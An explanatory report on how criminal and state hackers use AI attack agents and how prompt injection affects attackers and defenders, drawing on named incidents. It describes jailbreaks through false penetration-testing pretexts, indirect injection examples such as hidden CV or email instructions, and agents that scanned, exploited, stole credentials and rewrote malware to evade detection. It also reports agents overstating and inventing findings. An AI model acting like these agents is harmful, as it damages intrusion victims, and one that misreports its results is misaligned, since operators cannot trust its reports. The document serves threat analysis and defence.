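# AI agents in criminal and state hacking, and how prompt injection affects attackers and defenders

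## What are attack agents and prompt injection?

An attack agent is a language model connected to hacking tools and used to break into computer systems without permission. The model repeatedly picks a tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Criminal groups and state-backed hackers (both known as "threat actors") now use such agents, in some reported cases without a person directing the individual steps. Systems built this way are vulnerable to prompt injection, which happens when a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to process.

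This report covers attack agents and prompt injection together because an attack agent has to read its target. Whoever runs the target controls its web pages, files and error messages, and can use them to try to mislead the agent. Attackers can do the same to the email assistants and coding agents that ordinary organisations run. Much of the evidence on how much either side gains comes from companies that sell security products or the models themselves, so it matters who collected each figure and what they were able to see.

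### Vulnerabilities, patches and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software ought to prevent, such as reading another user's files or running their own code on the machine. A patch is the software maker's fix. An exploit is code or a sequence of actions that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch that many systems have not installed.

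Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch shows where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, find what changed, and work backwards to the mistake. Defenders are exposed during the patch gap, the time between a patch's release and its installation. They used to have a fair amount of time to install a patch, because working backwards from it took scarce specialists. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch that would have prevented it, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

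A proof of concept shows that someone can trigger a flaw on demand, often just by crashing the program, while an exploit uses the flaw to gain something for the attacker. When Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model 18 Firefox patches, it produced a crash for 14 and a working exploit for 8. They tested only the browser's JavaScript engine, so an attacker would still have had to make those eight exploits work in a complete browser and deliver them to a victim.

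### The stages of an intrusion

Getting from an exploit to stolen data takes several steps. The standard catalogue of them is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It groups attackers' techniques under "tactics", meaning the goals an intruder pursues along the way, and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, glosses each in plain words ("move through your environment", "steal data"). The list changes. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April 2026 version split the old tactic of defense evasion into two, stealth and defense impairment, so older reports count the stages differently from newer ones. Four stages are enough to follow most cases:

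- **Reconnaissance.** The attacker gathers information about the target, such as which of its machines face the internet and what software they run.
- **Entry.** An exploit, a stolen password or a deceived employee gives the attacker a first foothold.
- **Spread inside the network.** From that foothold the attacker collects more passwords and keys, gains higher permissions and reaches other machines. Security reports call the last of these "lateral movement".
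- **Theft of data.** The attacker gathers what is worth having and copies it out ("exfiltration"). Some intrusions go on to destroy or lock systems.

Penetration testers go through much the same sequence with the owner's permission, to find security holes before someone else does. Much of the software for running hacking agents comes from penetration testing. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers on such systems and their evaluation, two from 2023 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Below, "attack framework" means a ready-made package of hacking tools, agent roles and the software to connect them, even if it was published for legitimate testing, since criminals can download and use the same package.

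### One turn of the loop

The American standards institute NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by running a tool the model selected), and feeds the result into the next prompt. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory and standing instructions.

Suppose an operator has typed a single goal: get into the network of a certain company. One turn then goes like this.

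1. The harness assembles a prompt out of its standing instructions, the operator's goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model produces text. Part of that text names a tool and the inputs for it, say a scan of the company's web server.
3. The harness runs the scan. The model touches nothing itself.
4. The scan returns text, perhaps the server's software version, the contents of a page and an error message. The harness adds this to the record and calls the model again, and the model chooses what to do next: look up known vulnerabilities in that version, try another machine, or report back.

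At step 4, the agent receives the server's response, which the company controls. The next call puts that response in the same prompt as the operator's goal and the standing instructions written by the harness's developer. Every turn that touches the target adds more outside text, and if the harness keeps notes for later sessions, a planted sentence can end up in them too.

In a campaign that Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, analysed in July 2026, the harness was a framework called Hermes Agent, which provided terminal access and a link to the operator through the messaging service Telegram. A DeepSeek model did the reasoning, including the choice of targets.

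Automated attacks are much older than agents, and a fixed scanning script can look like an agent from outside because it also sends requests and reads the replies. But the script's author decided beforehand which replies it would look for. If a reply matches one of them, the script marks the machine or fires a stored exploit, and otherwise it moves on. *LLM Honeypot Explainer*, from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking, describes these traditional bots as deterministic and unable to adapt. An agent can act on a reply that nobody foresaw. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the agent in the campaign just mentioned worked out that its current targets were few and probably not exploitable, checked how widely other products were deployed, and chose a new target.

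This flexibility also exposes agents to prompt injection. An English sentence hidden in a web page has no effect on a script that is searching for version numbers, but an agent will interpret it and may obey it. Palisade Research used this difference when it built a decoy server with injections that conventional bots cannot trigger.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The programmer Simon Willison explains the problem with a toy translation program in *Prompt injection* (2025), a running series of posts. The developer writes an instruction to translate whatever follows into French, and the program pastes the user's text after it. If the user types a line cancelling that instruction and asks for a pirate poem in Spanish, the program may return the poem. Willison named this prompt injection in 2022, after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database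 command.

That was direct injection, because the person at the keyboard wrote the hostile text. In indirect injection, the writer has no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The candidate only has to know or guess that a model will read the CV. This works because current models enforce no boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt.

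Prompt injection does not always work. Developers train current models to give some sources of instruction priority over others, so Palisade Research's explainer is too simple when it says that the model follows the last instruction it receives. NIST lists this training among the available defences, along with filters and ways of marking untrusted text, but warns that none of them gives full protection. A demonstration that planted text misled one model once therefore establishes little unless we also know how often the attack works and on which models.

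A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past a model's guardrails, which are the training and filters developers use to make it refuse certain requests. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Willison tells them apart by asking whether anyone has combined trusted text with untrusted text. If no one has, it isn't prompt injection, however devious the wording. It is often quicker to ask who wrote the text and whom it works against.

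| | Who writes the text | Whom it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user of the model | The developer, whose restrictions the user wants to escape |
| Direct prompt injection | The user of an application | The application's builder, whose instructions the text overrides |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who controls something the model will read | Often the user, whose task the text disrupts or replaces |

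The categories partly overlap. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct injections together as "direct prompting attacks", since the user is the attacker in both, and it notes that planted text can itself contain a jailbreak. But the distinction matters in practice. Willison points out that a filter trained to catch jailbreaks may miss an email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. Such a request contains nothing forbidden and is a problem only because of who sent it.

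An attack agent's operator can jailbreak the model so that it agrees to hack, and within the same hour the target can inject instructions into the same model to disrupt its hacking. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind unless stated otherwise.

### Three degrees of autonomy

Accounts of AI hacking use "autonomous" to describe a wide range of attacks. We can distinguish three degrees of autonomy by where a person has to act before the attack can continue.

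In the first, **a person asks a model for help** with tasks such as writing a script, explaining an error or drafting a deceptive email, then carries out the attack themselves. Early research systems such as PentestGPT worked like this. According to He and colleagues, the model could reason about strategy, but its interface handled only text, so a human had to run the commands and relay the results.

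In the second, **a person directs an agent and approves key steps**. Between approvals, the agent runs commands and reads the results by itself, perhaps for long stretches.

In the third, **a pipeline runs unattended**. Someone sets a goal or a schedule and leaves.

*A double-edged bleeding edge*, a taxonomy by the security company Sophos' research team, classifies attacks slightly differently. It sorts them mainly by what the model contributes, into AI-generated, AI-augmented and AI-orchestrated attacks. The middle category includes malware that asks a model for new commands while it runs on the victim's machine, even though no person approves those commands. The top category includes GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) reported in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the model in that campaign explored networks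 and made tactical choices by itself, but that a human directed the final download of the stolen data. That puts the campaign in the second degree by the definitions used here.

Attackers who have an agent tool do not necessarily use it inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of these actors had misused Claude Code, a tool that can run commands by itself, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) had used the model for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network. Far more had used it to write malware. These percentages may not hold for attackers in general, because Anthropic cannot see what people do by hand or with competitors' models, and the study included only banned accounts whose activity the researchers could describe in enough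 detail.

The degree of autonomy also affects what planted text can do. If a person copies a target's web page into a chat window, an injection in the page can produce bad advice, which the person may notice. It can also leak the conversation. Willison describes a 2023 demonstration by Johann Rehberger in which text inside an uploaded image made OpenAI's GPT-4V send a summary of the private chat to an outside server. A supervised agent might act on the injected instruction several times before the next approval. In an unattended pipeline, nobody is watching, and the damage depends on which tools the harness provides.

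### Two agents, two readers

Sophos separates the malicious use of AI from the malicious targeting of AI because it says they call for different defences. An attack agent complicates this distinction a little, since it is an intruder's tool that other people can also target. Prompt injection therefore comes up in two situations.

In the first, an attack agent reads text that its target controls. The target may plant text meant to expose, stop or divert the agent, which is called defensive prompt injection. These aims correspond roughly to the three kinds of harm that NIST lists for indirect prompt injection: loss of private information, loss of availability, and loss of integrity, where the system pursues someone else's objective. NIST observes that the harm in many cases falls on the system's own user, and here that user is the intruder.

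In the second, an organisation's agent reads text that an attacker controls. Willison's usual example is an email assistant that is asked to summarise messages and finds one telling it to forward the others to an outside address and then delete them. The attacker only has to be able to send an email, and doesn't need a password or a traditional exploit.

An organisation can limit what its agent reads and what the agent can do while reading it. David C recommends, for example, that a model that processes email from random outsiders should have no access to privileged tools. The operator of an attack agent has less room to follow this advice, because reconnaissance consists of reading what the target puts out, and an agent without powerful tools would be of little use for breaking in.

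## How did attackers come to use AI agents?

Language models failed at most basic security tasks in 2023, Logan Graham told the US Congress in December 2025. Graham runs the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities. He said models began to complete these tasks reliably in 2024 and beat humans in some head-to-head competitions in 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

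Those were tests, and real attackers moved more slowly. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described how their methods changed in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In March 2025, attackers were still copying and pasting from a chat window to build malware or write deceptive emails. After Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, they had progressed to what Klein called "the most autonomous misuse we've seen".

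### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demand money for not publishing it. The operation, which Anthropic labelled GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The criminal wrote a file of instructions that Claude Code used throughout the operation, including preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords inside the networks it reached, wrote malware, and changed the malware when security software detected it. It then sorted the stolen records and analysed the victims' financial files to work out how much each could pay. In the ransom notes, which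 the agent also wrote, the criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

It is unclear how much the criminal directed the agent. In August Anthropic wrote that the agent made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take. Three months later the company said humans were "very much still in the loop" and directing the same operation. The session extracts it published are simulations, so outsiders cannot use them to determine how much the criminal directed. By the later description, the case fits the second degree of autonomy, in which a person directs an agent.

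### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

The group had built its own harness, which connected Claude Code to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Nearly all the tools were ordinary open-source penetration-testing programs. The harness split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of the model, so that each task looked legitimate alone. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Graham testified that they also spread the work over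 many accounts.

People kept a set of decisions for themselves:

| Stage | What the agent did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance and entry | Mapped several targets in parallel, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits | Whether to go from looking to breaking in |
| Spread inside the network | Collected passwords and keys and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use the stolen credentials, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
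| Theft of data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |

In one example Anthropic published, the agent worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and get a foothold, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent spent two to six hours inside a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes choosing which data to take.

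Anthropic inferred from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In its shorter summary, the company wrote that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The summary first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Klein and Graham both estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people.

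None of these figures includes the work of building the harness. Klein told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. The 80 to 90 percent is therefore a share of the labour of running the campaign, after skilled engineers had spent an unknown amount of time building the harness.

The agent was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check every result it claimed, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham told Congress that the campaign also could not progress without a person at certain points, and that it used no technique that security practitioners did not already know.

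### The dispute over the evidence

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that existing detections already covered the off-the-shelf techniques in it. Indicators of compromise are traces such as the tools an intruder used or the computers the attack came from. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that investigators usually publish them so that other organisations can check whether the same intruder has targeted them too. Without them, an organisation outside the 30 known targets had no way to find out whether it had also been attacked.

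Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated compared with standard tools, where the model had hallucinated, how often humans had stepped in, or how reliable the results were. A BleepingComputer article, archived in the AI Incident Database, quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "marketing guff" and notes that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can".

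Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with the company, and had not wanted to release them publicly. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Some defenders could then search for the group, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint. Easterly's remains unanswered because outsiders could not use private indicators to check how much the agent had done.

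Anthropic's own account partly answers Tentler, because it shows that the model did not reliably obey the attackers. It made things up and failed against most of its targets, and Murray suggests that the fabrications may explain the low success rate.

It is also unclear why Chinese state hackers would use an American service that watches for misuse. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have built something in-house, and speculated that the group wanted the US government to notice. Graham's simpler explanation was that Claude was good at coding and at working as an agent. He based the attribution to China on the network the group used to hide its origin, its choice of targets, and its working hours, which matched the Chinese office day, including lunch breaks and public holidays.

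Guru and colleagues added some technical details in June 2026. They reported that the agent exploited a flaw that let it pass requests through a public web server into the victim's internal cloud systems. It collected keys there, used them to reach more machines, and prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal. These details make the account easier to believe, but it still omits how often the agent failed, and all public information about the division of labour comes from the company whose model the attackers used.

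### What Google saw

Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigates for clients, and on its own hunting for malware. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, a program that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used against Ukraine. The program poses as an image generator while it queries a language model for commands that gather documents and system information, runs them, and sends the results to the attackers. It was the first malware Google had seen querying a model in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL lacks the loop that defines an agent, because it runs the commands blindly and does not return the results to the model for a next decision. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it.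 Google judged it unfinished and unable to break into anything.

The same researchers saw attackers use false pretexts to get around Gemini's guardrails. One China-linked attacker asked for vulnerabilities in a system that was already compromised. Gemini refused, but gave useful answers after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. An Iranian state group posed as students. While asking for help with a script, it pasted in its control server's address and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt its campaign.

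Google Threat Intelligence Group said in its summary that attackers had gone beyond using AI for "productivity gains", but it still classed the misuse as productivity gains in several individual cases. The February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* was more cautious overall, reporting that Google had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Google did see growing interest in agents. For example, APT31, a Chinese group, was trying out a published attack framework and having Gemini draw up test plans against specific American targets.

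This conflicts with GTG-1002 less than it seems to, because the Chinese campaign ran on Claude, where Google could not see it, and by Graham's account it used familiar techniques at greater scale. Google's tone later changed, and Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that by November 2026 the company was saying this era had arrived.

### The zero-day of May 2026

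The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for May 2026 describes the first case in which Google believed an attacker had developed a zero-day exploit with AI. Several prominent criminal groups had worked together to plan a mass attack. Among their exploits, Google's researchers found a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the login step that requires a second proof of identity after the password. The script worked against a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser. Google did not name the tool.

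The flaw was a logic error. A developer had hard-coded an assumption of trust that contradicted the rule that every login needs a second factor. Security testers have long used automated tools to scan code for known dangerous patterns or to feed a program odd inputs until it crashes. Neither approach is well suited to finding a misplaced assumption of trust in a login routine that runs without errors. Google argues that a language model can catch such a mistake because it can work out what the developer meant to do and compare that with the exceptions in the code.

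Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit. Its published evidence comes mostly from the script, which was full of explanatory notes like those in teaching material. Criminals do not normally include such notes in code they write for one another. The script also had detailed help menus and a textbook layout, and it gave the vulnerability a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google did not believe that the model was Gemini.

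These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. The public argument that a model found it is based on the type of flaw, which language models are well suited to spotting but a careful human reader could also notice.

The exploit may never have worked at scale. It needed a valid username and password, so the criminals would first have had to steal or buy one for every system they targeted. Google also found the script before the campaign began and reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which Google says "may have prevented its use". Early discovery is especially damaging to this kind of plan. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, explained in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*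 that extortionists have to keep changing victims, which makes it hard to use a secret flaw for long. Their best option is to hit many targets quickly. Errors in the exploit's implementation probably also got in the way, according to Notebookcheck's second-hand account.

### State research and early deployments

The state-backed groups in the May report used AI at an earlier stage, to look for vulnerabilities in bulk. Google singled out groups linked to China and North Korea. One group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and asked it about flaws in router software and a file-transfer protocol. Other attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude Code that contains more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases collected by the Chinese bug-reporting platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. With those cases in its prompt, a model examines new code more like an experienced specialist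 and notices logic errors it might otherwise miss.

APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether proof-of-concept exploits worked. Google thought the resulting stock of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. Some attackers also ran agents against deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their exploits reliable before using them in attacks. Google did not connect this research to any particular break-in.

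Google also reported signs that attackers were deploying agents. A suspected Chinese group used two published attack frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a lasting record of its findings about the target and used it to choose the next tool. The other checked whether suspected vulnerabilities were real. In February, Google had described a Chinese group trying out such software. This time it described use against actual targets, although it did not say that the agents broke into their systems.

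PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program discovered by the security company ESET, contained a small agent. It repeatedly sent Gemini a description of what was on the phone's screen, received instructions on where to tap or swipe, and carried them out. Unlike PROMPTSTEAL, it let the model base new instructions on the results of earlier ones. Hultquist told Help Net Security that similar malware was in circulation but mostly experimental.

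### Which attackers are the dangerous ones?

Guru and colleagues used their sample of 832 banned accounts to study what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. They summarized each account's activity, extracted 13,873 actions and matched them to MITRE's catalogue of techniques. Then they gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points are for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Another 35 depend on how much the model could contribute to the harm and through which product, with more points for tools that can automate actions. The last 30 are for actual or potential damage.

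Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 percent. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. But looking up accounts on a victim's systems also became more common, and building malware and other tools in advance became less common, which suggests that more of these people were using the model after they had broken in.

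Technical skill and the number of different techniques used, two traditional signs of a dangerous attacker, were poor guides to risk. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. The best single marker was lateral movement, which means moving between machines. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that gap may come from the scoring itself, because an attacker inside a live network can do more damage and will tend to score more points for it.

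GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out for its harness, which let the agent go from one stage of an attack to the next and choose what to probe without waiting for an operator. MITRE's catalogue had no entry for that ability, so counting techniques could not capture it. The explanation fits the case well, but it rests on a single case that the researchers picked because they already knew how dangerous it was. They also expect more attackers to use models inside victims' networks, until doing so no longer distinguishes dangerous accounts from the rest.

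## What did attack agents do in the intrusions reported since July 2026?

Outsiders could do little to check how much of GTG-1002 an agent had run, because all the details came from Anthropic. The evidence is better for several of the cases reported since July 2026, because the attackers left servers open to the internet or otherwise lost control of their files. Investigators could then read the agents' instructions and session logs, and sometimes the stolen data. That evidence comes from careless operators, though, and a more careful group running the same software might not appear in any report.

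### knaithe

In July 2026 Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking attacker who uses the names knaithe and KnYuan. In this campaign, mentioned earlier, the attacker sent orders through Telegram to a DeepSeek model running in the Hermes Agent framework. Following one order, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of a safe, isolated folder. This put the whole workspace on the internet, including target lists, exploit scripts, keys to AI services and the agent's session logs.

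One log, from 7 May 2026, covers an attack attempt from the choice of product onwards. Unit 42 recovered the operator's initial task but no later instructions, so the agent appears to have taken these steps by itself:

1. It picked Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and downloaded a public exploit for it. Using FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected systems, it found 84 installations. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the exploit.
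2. It gave up on Langflow, checked how widely ten families of product were installed, and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for popular new exploits. It settled on n8n, a program for automating workflows.
3. It downloaded a public n8n exploit and worked out from the patch notes which versions were still vulnerable.
4. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked the version on roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. The exploit needed a web form that anyone could open without logging in, and none of the three offered one. A scan of more than 50 others found none either, and the log ends there.

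The agent's judgement was mixed. It sensibly dropped Langflow because there were few installations and probably none it could exploit. It chose n8n partly because 258 GitHub users had starred the exploit. It took the stars as a sign that attackers used the exploit widely, but defenders and curious readers star such projects too. It didn't notice that the exploit needed an open form until it ran into login pages and reread the code.

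Unit 42 argues that the attack narrowly failed, because only the targets' settings prevented it and it would have succeeded against weaker systems. That is true of the exploits, but the agent found no suitable target among all the systems it examined. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes, but does not show how it arrived at that figure. An ordinary script could also check the version on 40 machines quickly.

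All the damage Unit 42 confirmed came from operations the attacker ran by hand with conventional scanners and scripts. The attacker copied data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product companies use to manage remote access, and ran commands on 11 servers hosting Marimo, a programming notebook. Unit 42 could not confirm that attacks on nine web servers and three VPN gateways succeeded. One manual target was a government body in Malaysia, which the attacker worked on for several days, using a proxy to hide on later visits. The agent, by contrast, targeted Chinese systems more or less indiscriminately, so the attacker seems to have kept the most valuable target for manual work.

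A model may still have helped with the manual campaigns. The attacker had given OpenAI's coding tool Codex full access to the folders used to develop exploits, and Unit 42 noticed that those folders matched the successful attacks, but it recovered no chat logs. Unit 42 counted more than 460 attempted targets across both kinds of work, though the total is uncertain because the attacker had deleted a file that listed others.

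### The Taiwan government intrusion

On 12 August 2026 Dream, an Israeli security company, said it had uncovered an AI-driven hacking campaign against a government. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack the next day. Secondary accounts disagree about the year, but it was 2026. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that the ministry issued its release on Thursday the 13th, and 13 August fell on a Thursday in 2026 but not in 2025.

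SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes Dream's evidence as a 160-megabyte archive of roughly 1,400 files, which Dream says is the attackers' entire workspace. Dream declined to share the data with Reuters or to name the government, according to a Reuters story in Al-Monitor (2026). The figures for what the attackers achieved therefore depend on one company's reading of files that outsiders cannot inspect. They are still better supported than an agent's own claims of success, because the archive contained stolen government data as well as records of the operation.

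The fullest technical account is *The Agentic AI threat cluster* by Tenable, which sells tools for finding security weaknesses. In the campaign it describes, the operator combined Hermes Agent, the framework that knaithe used, with OpenClaw, another open-source agent project, and added software that estimated which next step was most likely to work. The campaign ran from 1 to 4 July in 12 waves, each with up to eight agents working in parallel.

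The agents started from a single government portal. Such portals publish technical information about their login system so that other applications can connect to it, and the agents used this information to find 21 connected systems and work out how they fit together. They did not necessarily break into all 21. They also followed a link in the portal's code to a documentation site, where they found the national guide to single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services. Dream called the decision to follow the link fully autonomous.

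The agents downloaded two sample programs from the documentation and searched the code for flaws, but nothing they found led to a confirmed exploit. They got in instead by guessing passwords based on variations of employee identifiers and solving the CAPTCHA puzzles meant to block automated programs. In this way they compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. Standard security testing could have found the flaws behind these breaches. The campaign then expanded towards Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, government IT suppliers and a government email system. Tenable says the operation "reached" these organisations, which does not necessarily mean it broke into them.

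Accounts differ on how much of the attack people carried out. Amir Becker, Dream's chief strategy officer, called the degree of autonomy unprecedented for an attack on a government, and SecureWorld described the attack as "fully autonomous" in a headline. The ministry said the hackers had combined "manual operations with AI agent-assisted attacks", and named OpenClaw as an example, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. Many of the security professionals that SC Media reported on also stopped short of calling the attack fully autonomous. Kevin Surace, the head of the security company TokenCore, told Tenable's readers that he preferred "near-autonomous" because people had chosen the targets, defined the objectives and assembled the framework, and Tenable adopted his term.

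Dream and the ministry also had different evidence about the same events. Dream had the workspace where the agents kept their files, while the ministry could investigate the systems the agents attacked. If someone broke into an account by hand from another computer, that would leave traces in Taiwan but not necessarily in the agents' workspace. This may explain why the ministry mentioned manual work and Dream stressed autonomy, although the ministry has not said which steps were manual.

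Sources also disagree about how the model came to take part. Tenable writes that the agents got around their own guardrails by presenting the operation as an authorised penetration test, while according to Surace, people reportedly persuaded the model. Tenable calls the technique novel, but the operators of GTG-1002 had told Claude much the same story in 2025.

The attackers' identity is uncertain. The ministry referred to overseas hackers but named no country. Dream found that the operators wrote to each other in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, whereas the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. The choice of targets also fits earlier Chinese intelligence gathering against Taiwan. Tenable thought a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker was most likely responsible, and a state operation almost as likely. It also considered an outsider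 planting false clues, and noted that no other company had confirmed Dream's analysis.

The ministry says its own monitoring unit detected the attacks in July and Taiwan's National Institute for Cyber Security began sending alerts on 20 July. According to Focus Taiwan's summary, the Financial Times credits Dream with detecting the intrusion first. Either way, the alerts started 16 days after the last wave in Dream's timeline, too late to interrupt it.

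### Credential theft in under six hours

*From Prompting to Autonomy*, an edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's AI Threat Tracker published on 8 September 2026, drew partly on break-ins that Mandiant had investigated. In one, from the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who apparently wanted money broke into an organisation's cloud account.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker set up an AI coding chatbot there, along with a prompt and instructions for several agents, including written playbooks for each part of the job. The agents then scanned other organisations' systems for vulnerabilities and collected passwords and keys. When a scan failed, they diagnosed the problem and fixed it. They also kept changing the internet addresses they worked from. CyberInsider reports that none of this required continuous human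 input.

The agents compromised thousands of third-party credentials. Their traffic looked like the activity of a legitimate business because it came from the hacked organisation's own cloud account. We can't infer from the number of stolen credentials how many further break-ins they led to.

*Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the attackers planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours. That period began after they had compromised the cloud account, so it excludes the time they spent getting in. SiliconANGLE also calls the playbooks "preconfigured". If the attackers had written them for earlier operations, the six-hour figure understates the human work that went into this one.

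Google's researchers considered the techniques familiar but were struck by how quickly and independently the agents combined them. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes the model in such attacks as "a participant rather than an advisor". That description fits this case because the agents ran the scans themselves and decided how to handle errors.

Google found a second operation of this sort on an exposed server. The operation ran a platform called "Recon", which had files of instructions and background knowledge for agents, and a store for their memory. A later version had a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. A Chinese espionage group tried to use Gemini to design a framework that would carry out the early steps of an intrusion by itself, but never got past trying to build it. Google disabled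 the accounts and other assets involved.

### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a system that its researchers named exploit_agent. They found it on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen data.

The system automates the method described at the start of this report, in which an attacker works backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) and *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describe the same sequence. Several agents, connected to both commercial and locally hosted models, continuously watch popular web software for patches. When a patch appears, they compare the code before and after to infer the flaw. They then draft an exploit, which the system runs automatically.

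The same server held data from victims, which suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google also found scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a victim's network and installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted webshells left by rival attackers.

Google has not attributed the system to a particular group or state. It calls the operators Russian-speaking because of comments in the code. One comment is an instruction to enter the keys for AI services in a configuration file, not in a chat. That instruction is meant for whoever sets up the system, so the person who wrote it may not be the person who ran the attacks.

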